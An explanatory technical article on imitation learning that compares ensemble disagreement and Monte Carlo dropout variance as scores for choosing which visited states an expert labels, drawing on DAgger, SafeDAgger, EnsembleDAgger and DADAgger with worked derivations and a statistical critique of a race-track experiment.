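# Ensemble disagreement and dropout variance as signals for choosing which states a human expert labels

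## Why a learner has to choose which states the expert sees

Imitation learning trains a controller from examples of an expert doing a task. The controller, or policy, is a function that takes a state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and returns an action, such as a steering angle. A computer records each state the expert encounters and the action the expert takes in it, and a learning algorithm fits a policy to these pairs. The policy being trained is called the learner. The expert may be a person, but in most experiments in this field the expert is another program.

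Ensemble disagreement and dropout variance are two scores for deciding which further states the expert should label with the correct action. To measure ensemble disagreement, engineers train several policies separately for the same task and compare how far their actions differ in a given state. To measure dropout variance, they run a single neural network several times, switching off a random part of its units each time, and measure how much its actions vary. The learner asks the expert about states with high scores. Such scores are needed because the simplest form of imitation learning has a weakness, and the standard remedy requires a lot of labeling from the expert.

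### How a copied policy drifts

The simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits the policy only to the demonstrations. The learner's own actions then determine which states it meets, and the policy can fail when these differ from the kinds of states the expert met. A slight steering error puts the car a little closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove. The demonstrations contain nothing about that position, so the learner's next action is likely to be worse.

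Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the number of mistakes a cloned policy makes. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be about Tε. With drift it can reach T²ε, because one early mistake can leave the learner in states where it gets everything else wrong too. For an error rate of one in 10,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes per run and the second gives 100. The second figure is a worst case. Some problems come close to it, but a typical task may not.

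The same authors saw drift in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., their expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from well away. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration started from that position. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by the expert brought no improvement because the laps were nearly identical and none contained a recovery. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem with a small drone in a forest. Human pilots turned early, so most of the training images showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learner then headed for a tree at closer range than any pilot had.

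The effect of drift depends on the learner. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested learners on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with a flawless simulated expert. A linear classifier did much better when it also received corrections in the states it had visited, but deep decision trees did just as well without these corrections. With enough data, a policy that can copy the expert almost exactly makes few of the mistakes that start the drift.

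### The DAgger loop and its bill

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs like this:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm fits a first policy.
2. That policy performs the task while a computer records every state it visits.
3. For each visited state, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
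5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the policy from the round that did best on a validation test. In a common variant, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round, so that clumsy early policies do not fill the data with irrelevant states.

The learner's mistakes now become training examples. Once Mario has stood against a wall, the collection contains that position and the action that frees him. In theory, after enough rounds and with a suitable loss function, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows as uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the pooled states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that gap if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The gain over behavioural cloning is therefore large where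 an expert can recover quickly from a mistake, but it may vanish where a mistake is fatal, because u can then grow with T. Recovery was possible in the kart game, where the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

Every step the learner takes needs a label, so ten rounds of 1,000 steps need 10,000 labels, on top of the demonstrations. In the kart experiment, a human expert gave about 1,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, which is more than an hour of steering at five commands a second. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, collected up to 390,000 states per round when they ran DAgger in a racing simulator. The simulator runs at 30 control steps a second, so a person labelling in real time would need over three and a half hours for a round of that size.

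Much of that effort does little to improve the learner. Two successive camera frames on a straight road are nearly identical, and the learner probably steers correctly in both. If the expert can label only 10 per cent of the 10,000 states, a person or an algorithm has to choose which 1,000 to label.

### Why a person's labels are dear

The number of labels a person provides understates the burden of providing them. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that each time a robot calls for help, it interrupts the person's other work, and that switching between human and automatic control adds a delay to the time spent helping. A follow-up, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), defines the burden of one run as C × (L + I), where C is the number of times the person takes over, L is the delay of a switch in time steps, and I is the number of actions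 per takeover. If L is 10, collecting 100 labels takes 300 steps of the person's time in twenty takeovers of five actions each, but only 110 in a single takeover.

The expert's labels may also be inaccurate. In plain DAgger, the learner flies the drone while the pilot moves a joystick that has no effect on it. Ross and colleagues on the forest project found that pilots turned too hard because they could not see what their commands would have done, and that they reacted late to movements they had not chosen. The team drew a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would lead, and replayed the video at a third of its speed. The slower replay improved accuracy but tripled the viewing time.

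In a pilot study, Laskey and colleagues had ten Berkeley students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations. They then steered it through 40 more, and separately used a mouse to label 40 of the learner's own attempts while watching them on video at half speed. Policies trained only on steered demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for policies trained on the first 20 demonstrations and the labelled attempts.

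That gap has two possible causes. The learner's attempts led into awkward states, which are harder to learn from, and the labels themselves may have been poor. To check the labels, the researchers had five of the students steer some demonstrations and then try to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. The sample was tiny, but the students had steered through these states themselves, so the mismatch cannot be explained by unfamiliar states.

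Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches back and forth between the human expert and the learner during a run, the expert feels the car respond late and begins to overcorrect. Their simulated driving test started with 10,000 labels and added 2,000 more in each of five rounds. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took a larger share of the driving. The researchers suspect that the expert's labels got worse, but they did not measure label quality.

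Few of the experiments on choosing states could have detected any of this. Zhang and Cho, for instance, observe that constant labelling exhausts a human driver, but their expert was a rule-based controller with full access to the simulator. Such a controller doesn't tire, and it labels states during a skid as accurately as states on a straight road.

### Choosing states and handing over control

An algorithm can reduce the expert's work either after a run or during it. After a run, it can pick which recorded states the expert should label. During a run, it can decide at every step whether the learner keeps control or the expert takes over. These are quite different problems, although papers often treat them as one. Selection after a run can wait until every state has a score and then take the highest-scoring tenth, and a bad pick only wastes a label. A handover has to happen immediately,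 usually when a score crosses a threshold fixed beforehand, and a bad decision can wreck the car. Handing over also changes the data, because the run continues from wherever the expert has steered. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement only to select recorded states, and contrasts this with earlier work that used a learner's uncertainty to keep the run safe.

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger makes both decisions with one signal, and the signal is the main alternative to disagreement. It rests on the discrepancy, the distance between the learner's action and the expert's in the same state:

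‖learner's action − expert's action‖² > τ

If the squared distance exceeds the threshold τ, the state counts as unsafe, so the expert takes over and the state goes into the training data. Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025 for steering angles from −1 to 1, so a difference of more than 0.05 made a state unsafe. After the initial training, about 22 per cent of the examples exceeded the threshold.

This rule is a very good test of whether the learner is deviating from the expert, but computing it at every step saves no labels, because each computation requires the expert's action. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) call the exact rule SafeDAgger* to distinguish it from the approximation that Zhang and Cho ran. Zhang and Cho used a second, smaller network, trained on states the expert had already labelled, to predict from the learner's internal image features whether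 the discrepancy would exceed τ, without consulting the expert.

The approximation worked well in the simulator. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy drove the test tracks perfectly, while the DAgger policy improved much more slowly. The number of labels does not explain the difference, because both trained on the same number of new examples in each round (30,000, then 30,000, then 10,000), with DAgger's drawn at random from everything it had collected. SafeDAgger's examples came from runs in which the expert took over whenever the second network predicted trouble. Its advantage may therefore have come partly from picking better states out of the recording and partly from visiting better states in the first place, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

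### Disagreement as a substitute

Measuring disagreement among several policies requires no expert action and no second network trained to predict errors. The idea predates DAgger. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied it in *Query by Committee* (1992), where a learner must find a yes-or-no rule and can choose which inputs to ask about. At any point, many rules fit the answers so far. The best input to ask about is one for which half of those rules give yes and half give no, because either answer eliminates half of them.

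For most models, nobody can compute where that even split lies. So they proposed training a committee of an even number of students on the same data, each drawn at random from the rules that still fit, and asking about an input that divides them equally. Their simplest illustration is the game of guessing a number between 0 and 1 from answers of "higher" or "lower". Ten questions that each halve the remaining interval shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length, while ten questions at random points leave about a sixth on average. A large committee comes close to perfect halving, and even a small one can do well. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that with two members the error falls exponentially in the number of questions, as long as the information gained per question stays above some positive floor.

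These results assume that the teacher's answers contain no noise, that the students can represent the true rule exactly, and that the committee is a fair sample of all the rules that fit those answers. Seung and colleagues left open whether architectures other than their two toy models behave the same way. None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold for a handful of neural networks trained on a pilot's joystick movements. The inputs also come from the learner's own runs, so they change each time the learner does.

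The assumption about noise matters most for driving. Suppose a learner has to pass parked cars on a two-lane road. In many demonstrations the car is 30 metres behind an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the expert goes left in half of them and right in the other half. The learner cannot predict the next choice, and another thousand demonstrations from that spot would not change the split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation that more data do not remove. If the learner steers too late and ends up three metres from the obstacle, where there are no demonstrations, it is also uncertain, but because it lacks examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few labels might resolve it.

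Human experts introduce a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act on memory as well as on what is in front of them, so the same person may do different things in the same state. Kelly and colleagues add that a human driver has information the learner never receives. Better inputs would therefore remove some of the apparent randomness, but more labels of the same kind would not. A query is worthwhile only for epistemic uncertainty, which Menda and colleagues intend the spread of their ensemble to capture. To use the spread this way, they assume that the expert mostly favours one action in each state.

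The case for spending a label budget on disputed states comes down to three premises:

1. Where the policies agree, the learner is right, so the expert can skip the state.
2. Where they disagree, training data are missing.
3. Where data are missing, a label from the expert improves the learner.

Haridas and colleagues start from a slightly different principle, that states outside the training data cause more disagreement. If that always held, agreement would indicate a familiar state. The first premise would then follow, assuming the learner acts correctly wherever it has data. The second premise would not, because familiar states could cause disagreement even if all unfamiliar ones did, for instance 30 metres behind that parked car. The third premise depends on the expert as much as on the learner. The students in Berkeley labelled many states that no demonstration had reached, and their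 policies came out worse than those trained on demonstrations alone.

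## How an ensemble and dropout each produce a variance

### The spread across an ensemble

For an ensemble of M policies, the usual measure of disagreement in a visited state is the variance of their actions:

variance = (1/M) × Σ (aₘ − ā)²

Here aₘ is the action of member m, and ā is the average of the M actions. Suppose five members predict a steering angle between −1 and 1. On a straight road they give 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.08, which average 0.10 and have a variance of 0.0002. When the car has two wheels on the verge, they give −0.6, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.7. The average is again 0.10, but the variance is 0.22, which is 1,100 times as large. A learner that steered by the average would turn the wheel equally far in both states, so we cannot tell from the average which state needs a label.

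Many robots need several numbers per action. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that appears in several of these experiments, needs six. The usual score is then the average of the components' variances. Averaging dilutes disagreement about a single joint. If the variance is 0.22 for one joint and 0.0002 for each of the other five, the score is only 0.037. Engineers also have to put the components on a common scale before averaging, because an angle in degrees has about 3,300 times the variance of the same angle in radians.

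Actions such as "left" and "right" have no average. Haridas and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement by entropy in such cases. The simplest version, vote entropy, uses the share vₐ of members whose first choice is action a:

vote entropy = −Σ vₐ log₂ vₐ

Five votes for the same action give 0 bits, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. Vote entropy ignores how strongly each member favours its choice. Suppose one member gives "left" a probability of 51 per cent and another gives it 49. Their votes differ, so the vote entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, even though their predictions are nearly identical. Mutual information avoids this by using the probabilities themselves:

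mutual information = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the members

For these two members, the difference is about 0.0003 bits. If one gave "left" 99 per cent and the other gave it 1 per cent, the difference would be 0.92 bits. The subtracted term estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, which is present in each member's own prediction, and the difference estimates the epistemic uncertainty. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) separate the two to find informative points for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled.

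Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, allow the same separation for continuous actions. Each network predicts both an action and a variance around it, and its loss function penalises wrong actions and variances that are too small. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted actions. If all five members on the verge also predicted a variance of 0.05, the total would be 0.27, of which 0.22 is disagreement. Menda and colleagues left the predicted variances out of EnsembleDAgger because networks that output only an action are easier to train. They did this even for HalfCheetah, where the expert's actions varied at random and, by their account, including the predicted variances would have been appropriate.

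### Why the members part ways away from the data

A linear policy shows exactly where the disagreement comes from. Its action is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where x lists the features of the state and w lists the weights. Each member starts with random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps to reduce the squared error on the demonstrations. For a demonstrated state xᵢ with expert action aᵢ, the adjustment is proportional to

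(aᵢ − w·xᵢ) × xᵢ

which is a number times the state itself. The sum of all adjustments is therefore a combination of demonstrated states. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the span of the data. Any part of the initial weights at right angles to that span is the same after training as before.

Now suppose that every member fits the demonstrations exactly. The demonstrations then fix the part of w that lies inside the span, so it is identical in all members, and the members differ only in the leftover part. A new state x likewise has a part inside the span, which every member treats alike, and a part outside it, x_out, which meets nothing but untouched initial weights. If those weights were drawn independently with variance σ₀², then across members

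variance at x = σ₀² × ‖x_out‖²

For example, let the two features be the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the road, in suitable units. The expert always drives parallel to the road, and every demonstration consists of the state (1, 0) and the action −0.5. Each member learns a first weight of −0.5 and keeps its initial second weight. If σ₀ is 0.1, the variance is 0 at (1, 0) and 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 at (1, 3), where the car is at an angle to the road.

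At (2, 0) the variance is also 0, though no demonstration went that far from the centre. All the members extend the same straight line to that state. If the expert steers much harder near the edge of the road, the members will all be wrong by the same amount. In this model, the score measures whether a state points in a new direction, not how far it lies from the data along a direction the data already covers.

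*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) gives the general result that, in linear models with more weights than data, each member ends at the solution closest to its starting weights among those that fit the data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) derives a similar formula for models with random features. If the features are Gaussian, the variance at a point is proportional to the squared size of the part the data leave unexplained. A counterexample in the paper shows that without this assumption, the variance can also depend on the point in other ways.

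Neural networks are not linear, but *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) reports that, with 1,000 training examples, ensembles of ordinary networks and of linearised ones had similar variances and were similarly good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The relative performance of the different ensembles stayed roughly the same when they were trained on all 50,000 images of a standard collection. The linear formula is therefore a fair guide to how real ensembles behave, but not an exact one.

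The formula also shows that the score depends on choices unrelated to the task. Doubling the spread of the initial weights quadruples every variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the variance due to initialisation vanishes as networks grow if engineers shrink the initial weights in the customary way. Because σ₀² multiplies every state's score equally, it doesn't affect which states are in the highest-scoring tenth of a recording, but an engineer who uses a fixed threshold for calling the expert has to reset it for each architecture.

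Another such choice is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. It shrinks the leftover part of the weights a little at every step, so with enough training all linear members would agree everywhere. Members that share a starting point already have the same leftover part.

### What resampling adds

The ensemble formula has no term for the number of demonstrations. A thousand copies of one demonstration span the same directions as a single copy, so the variance stays the same. This is harmless when labels are noise-free, because one label is enough, but when they are noisy, a prediction based on three examples should be trusted less than one based on three thousand, and a plain ensemble may give both the same variance.

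Bootstrap resampling makes an ensemble's variance at a state depend on how many demonstrations cover that state. Before training, each member gets its own dataset of n examples, drawn at random with replacement from the n available. Some examples appear more than once, and each has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a given member's set. If a rare state has only one demonstration, more than a third of the members never train on it, and they may well disagree with the rest there. With three demonstrations, the share that trains on none of them falls to about 5 per cent.

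Resampling also makes the variance across members shrink as labels accumulate when the expert's labels conflict. Suppose the expert's actions in one state have a variance of 1, and each member learns the average of its own sample. With n labels, the variance across members is 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten labels and 0.001 for a thousand. Members trained without resampling would all learn the same average, so their variance would be zero in both cases.

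Resampling the training data cannot make ensemble members disagree where the labels are all the same. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks on eleven points between −1 and 1, all with a target of zero except the rightmost. A plain ensemble fitted the points and had almost no spread, even far outside the data. A bootstrapped ensemble spread widely to the right of the rightmost point, because some members had never trained on that point. To the left of the data, it again had almost no spread, because every resampled set contained only zeros there.

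The near-total agreement of the plain ensemble is consistent with the linear formula. With one input and a constant term, any two different points span every direction, so only the nonlinear part of a network can produce disagreement. A learner on a straight road could have the same problem as the bootstrapped ensemble. If nearly all demonstrations show steering close to zero, every resampled set does too, and the members may agree on zero in places where the expert would turn.

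Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each ensemble member a second network whose random weights never change. Training adjusts the first network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members then agree on the data, but their fixed networks make them differ elsewhere. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, and with suitable noise added to the labels, this procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Of four methods tested on a task where a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright, only the ensemble with fixed networks ever earned a positive reward, while a bootstrapped ensemble without them earned none. This result supports the diagnosis of what plain ensembles lack, but the task was reinforcement learning, where an agent explores for rewards, so it doesn't show that the remedy would reduce the number of labels an imitation learner needs.

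### How dropout makes many networks out of one

Because an ensemble requires training M networks, Haridas and colleagues imitated one with dropout. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at each step, which makes the network less dependent on particular combinations of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, the method used to compute the dropout score, leaves it on and draws a new random pattern of disabled units, called a mask, for each of N passes.

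*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the theoretical case for this. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, which starts broad and narrows to a posterior once data arrive. Weights drawn from the posterior give different outputs wherever the data leave the answer uncertain, so the spread of those outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. For a large network, the exact posterior cannot be computed in practice.

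Gal and Ghahramani looked for an approximation to the posterior among the distributions produced by randomly deleting units from a network with one set of weights. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with a suitable weight penalty, finds the member of this family closest to the posterior of a probabilistic model called the deep Gaussian process. On this reading, each dropout pass uses weights drawn from an approximate posterior. The full predictive variance is the variance over the passes plus a constant for observation noise, which is the same in every state and so does not affect which states score highest.

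They illustrated the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last measurement, a network with dropout turned off gave an absurd prediction with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the average prediction was still absurd, but the predictions varied widely between passes. The size of this spread depended heavily on the network's activation function. With one function, they had to draw bands of eight standard deviations to make the spread easy to see, compared with two for the other networks.

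For a linear policy the variance has a simple formula. Let p be the probability of dropping an input. Each term wᵢxᵢ becomes zero with probability p and wᵢxᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise, which leaves the average output at w·x. The average square of one term is (1 − p) × (wᵢxᵢ)²/(1 − p)², or (wᵢxᵢ)²/(1 − p). Subtracting the squared average, (wᵢxᵢ)², leaves (wᵢxᵢ)² × p/(1 − p). The masks for different inputs are independent, so the variances add up:

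dropout variance = p/(1 − p) × Σ (wᵢxᵢ)²

*Alpha-Divergences in Variational Dropout* (2017) gives the same factor p/(1 − p) for a variant that multiplies the inputs by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off.

Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 3) and p = 0.1. The two terms are 2 and −3, their squares sum to 13, and the variance is 13 × 0.1/0.9 = 1.44. Listing all the possible masks gives the same figure:

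| Inputs kept | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | −1.11 |
| First only | 0.09 | 2.22 |
| Second only | 0.09 | −3.33 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The outputs average −1, and their average square is 2.44, which leaves a variance of 1.44.

This formula depends only on the network and the state. The variance quadruples when the features double, whether or not the expert has demonstrated the larger values. It can also be large where the output is small. At (1, 2), for example, the terms are 2 and −2, so the output is 0 and the variance is 0.89. The variance is high far from the origin, so it looks like a response to unfamiliar states if the training data happen to lie near the origin.

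### The missing count of data

The dropout formula has no term for the amount of data. Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, and he and his colleagues restated it in 2018 with a corrected derivation. Suppose an engineer trains a network of any design to minimise its average loss under dropout, then repeats the training on the same dataset with every example repeated a thousand times. The average loss is the same function of the weights in both cases, so the best weights and the spread of the dropout passes are also the same. Osband and colleagues concede that the duplicated dataset is somewhat contrived, but they also fitted a small nonlinear network to growing amounts of data. The dropout spread did not narrow, while the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble behaved much more reasonably.

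Data can still influence the score through the weights. Under dropout, the expected squared error in a training state is

(average action − expert's action)² + dropout variance

so training pushes the variance down in the states it covers and nowhere else. This is the best reason to expect a lower spread on familiar states. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) proves that in a fully optimised network with an infinitely wide dropout layer, the variance on the training set falls to zero. A wide layer can spread a computation over many units, so that losing a few of them hardly matters. The theorem covers only the training set, however, and the spread elsewhere may shrink too.

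In a narrow model the push is weak, because the weights also have to produce the right action. The car from the earlier example makes this concrete. With dropout at p = 0.1, training on the state (1, 0) settles on a first weight of −0.45, a compromise between matching the expert's −0.5 and reducing the variance. Suppose the untouched second weight is 0.1. The two methods then score the three states as follows:

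| State | Ensemble variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), demonstrated | 0 | 0.0225 |
| (2, 0), farther from the centre | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 3), at an angle to the road | 0.09 | 0.0325 |

Dropout would send (2, 0) to the expert first, which may be a good choice, since no demonstration went there. But if the expert labels it −1.0, in line with the first demonstration, the best first weight is still −0.45. The score of (2, 0) therefore stays at 0.09 after retraining, and a thousand more such labels would not change it. If the expert instead labels (1, 3) with 1.0, and the learner trains equally on that state and (1, 0), the dropout variance at (1, 3) rises from 0.0325 to 0.163, while the ensemble variance there drops to zero. For a method that picks states to label, a variance that doesn't fall after labeling is a worse fault than a wrong overall scale, because the learner can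 keep selecting states the expert has already labeled.

The variance rises at (1, 3) because the new label is a large action, which requires a large weight. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived this effect for a one-layer linear network that estimates a single number. The network's dropout variance is proportional to the square of that number and otherwise depends only on p and the network's size. They checked the formula with 500 units and 3,200 target values averaging 10, for which it predicts a variance of 0.050 at p = 0.2 and 0.199 at p = 0.5.

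The measured dropout variance at p = 0.2 was 0.058 when the targets had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. At p = 0.5 the corresponding values were 0.214 and 0.249. A hundredfold increase in label variance from noise therefore raised the dropout variance by less than a third. Verdoja and Kyrki also conclude from their derivation that the amount of data does not affect the dropout variance, but their experiments did not test this.

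They trained a larger network on noisy data with a constant average of 0.5. When the last layer had a bias, a constant that dropout does not affect, training drove the other weights to zero and the bias alone produced the output, so the dropout variance disappeared. Without the bias, the variance was the same for all inputs and grew with p. In further tests on noise-free curves, the spread grew with the height of the curve.

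In steering, dropout variance may therefore be high on sharp turns just because they need large actions. The dropout version of DADAgger, by Haridas and colleagues, collected a larger proportion of turns than plain DAgger. The scale effect would produce this pattern, but the learner may also have lacked data on turns. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when the outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the scale effect.

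### Tuning or learning the dropout probability

The standard reply to Osband is to tune p. An engineer can try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out data. Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), had already described a way to optimise p from the Bayesian reading of dropout. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, developed this into a method that learns each layer's p by gradient descent, along with the weights. Gradient descent cannot directly adjust the probability of an on-off switch, so the method replaces the switch with a smooth version whose values lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends.

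The loss function has two parts that push p in opposite directions. The prediction error pushes p down, because noise makes the predictions worse. The other part contains the entropy of the switch, which pushes p towards 0.5, and the method divides this part by the number of training examples. With few examples p stays near 0.5, and as the data grow it should fall towards zero.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line, with datasets of 10 to 10,000 points and networks of three hidden layers with 1,024 units each. The epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, as expected, but the dropout probability p only fell from near 0.5 in all layers to between 0.2 and 0.4. In a one-layer model with fixed weights, the variance is proportional to p/(1 − p), which would fall from 1 to between 0.67 and 0.25. That is at most a fourfold reduction for a thousand times as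 much data, while the variance of an ordinary fitted line falls about a thousandfold. The comparison is rough because the weights of a deep network also change, but it suggests that p adapts slowly.

On a dataset of handwritten digits, p reached zero in the first two layers once there were enough examples, but changed relatively little in the last two. In most layers, p also rose with the number of units. In a test where an agent had to balance a pendulum on a cart, the learned p and the uncertainty both fell as data came in, but the agent's reward only matched that of an earlier system with p fixed at 0.1. Osband and colleagues accept that learning p improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges or how large the remaining error is.

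How much a learned p helps also depends on how the score is used. *BFBrain* (2023), a particle physics project that trains a classifier by active learning, adopted Concrete Dropout because its developers considered it unprincipled, at the very least, to compare uncertainties between labelling rounds under a fixed p. A learner that calls the expert whenever the variance crosses a threshold also needs a stable scale. If the learner instead selects the highest-scoring tenth of a recording after a run, p does not affect the selection in the linear formula for given weights, because p/(1 − p) multiplies every state's score equally. A deep network has one p per layer, and changing some of them more than others can alter the ranking. But p never depends on the state, so it cannot reflect how often the expert has labelled each region.

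*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) defends a fixed p on other grounds. It treats the dropout noise as part of the prior, the assumptions made before any data arrive, so p need not change with the data. This justifies dropout as a statistical model but does little to justify the score. If the masks belong to the prior, the data have to enter through a separate calculation over the weights, and a program that only redraws the masks N times never does that calculation.

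Imitation learning research has made little use of tuning the dropout rate, p. In *DropoutDAgger*, the predecessor of EnsembleDAgger, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) assume that the outputs of dropout passes cluster in states like those the expert has labelled and spread out in others. They recommend choosing p by grid search or with Concrete Dropout, but they kept it at 0.05 in their main experiments and left relearning it in every round to future work.

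### A comparison on one curve

A year later, Menda and colleagues compared the two methods in the appendix to *EnsembleDAgger* and chose the ensemble. The task was to learn the curve sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(4πx) from eight points. Their reference was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the whole unknown curve as random. Its uncertainty is close to zero at noise-free data points and grows with distance from them, at a rate that depends on the assumed smoothness of the curve. A computer can calculate this uncertainty exactly for a problem this small.

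They trained three alternatives with networks of the same size:

- an ensemble of ten networks that output only a value, for 300 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data);
- an ensemble of ten networks that also predict a variance, as in deep ensembles, for 2,400 epochs;
- a single network with dropout at p = 0.25, also for 2,400 epochs.

The spreads of both ensembles looked more like the Gaussian process's spread than the dropout network's did. The main experiments used the simpler ensemble because each of its networks needed only 300 epochs of training, an eighth of the dropout network's 2,400. But training all ten networks in the ensemble takes 3,000 epochs, which is more than the dropout network needs.

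The evidence is limited, since Menda and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye on a single curve. They acknowledge that the points contained no noise, which hides possible advantages of dropout and of networks that predict a variance, and that they omitted a training step recommended for deep ensembles. They also rescaled each method's standard deviations to have the same sum as the Gaussian process's. The comparison therefore tests whether each method is uncertain in the right places, without any disadvantage dropout might have had from a badly chosen overall scale. This is what matters for ranking recorded states, but a threshold for handing over control depends on the actual size of the variance, which the rescaling discards.

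The Gaussian process relies on an assumption about smoothness, so matching it doesn't prove that a method finds the states where the learner is wrong. A plain ensemble also doesn't reliably match it. In Osband and colleagues' test with eleven data points, the predictions of a plain ensemble of smaller networks had almost no spread outside the data.

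## Labelling the most disputed states after a run

The simplest way to use disagreement is to let the learner finish its run and then show the expert only the states with the highest scores. DADAgger, by Haridas and colleagues, adds this filter to DAgger. One round of the ensemble version runs like this:

1. The first of the M policies performs the task while a computer records every visited state.
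2. All M policies predict an action for each recorded state, and the algorithm computes the variance of their predictions.
3. The algorithm keeps the fraction α of states with the highest variance and discards the rest.
4. The expert labels the states that remain.
5. The algorithm adds the new labels to the dataset and retrains all M policies on it.

If a run has 1,000 steps and α is 0.1, the expert labels 100 states per round. Setting α to 1 reduces the method to DAgger. The final policy is a version of the first ensemble member, and the other members only score states.

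The dropout version replaces the M policies with N passes through one network, so extra passes add almost nothing to the training time. Haridas and colleagues ran their experiments with this version, so their results are evidence about dropout variance. The ensemble version could behave differently.

### Five runs on a race track

The main test used Car Racing, a simulator in which a network receives an image and returns a steering action. The learner began with 1,139 labelled examples and went through ten rounds. Haridas and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds for each setting and counted the runs that led to a successful lap. For comparison, they also had the expert label randomly chosen visited states. The number of successful runs out of five was:

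| How the algorithm chose states | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance, 10 passes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout variance, 25 passes | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| At random | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The case for disagreement depends on the middle column, where dropout selection worked in every run and random selection worked in 40 per cent. Haridas and colleagues give a p-value below 0.003 for this difference but don't name the test. They give every success rate an error of 20 percentage points. The gap of 60 points is three times that error, which would correspond to a p-value of 0.0027. If they calculated the p-value this way, it is too low, because both success rates are uncertain and the error of their difference is larger than either error alone.

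Fisher's exact test suits such small numbers better. Three of the five random runs failed, and none of the five runs with 10 passes did. If the selection rule made no difference, the three failures would be equally likely to fall on any of the 120 possible sets of three runs. Ten of those sets contain only random runs, so the one-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. Pooling the 10-pass and 25-pass runs lowers it to 0.022, but this treats them as ten independent runs of one method, which is doubtful if both settings used the same seeds. Random selection was probably worse here, but five runs are weak evidence for it.

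Another 60-point gap separates 25 passes from 10 passes at α = 0.1. The paper describes this difference as not statistically significant. Fisher's test gives it a one-sided p-value of 0.083, the same as for the gap at α = 0.2.

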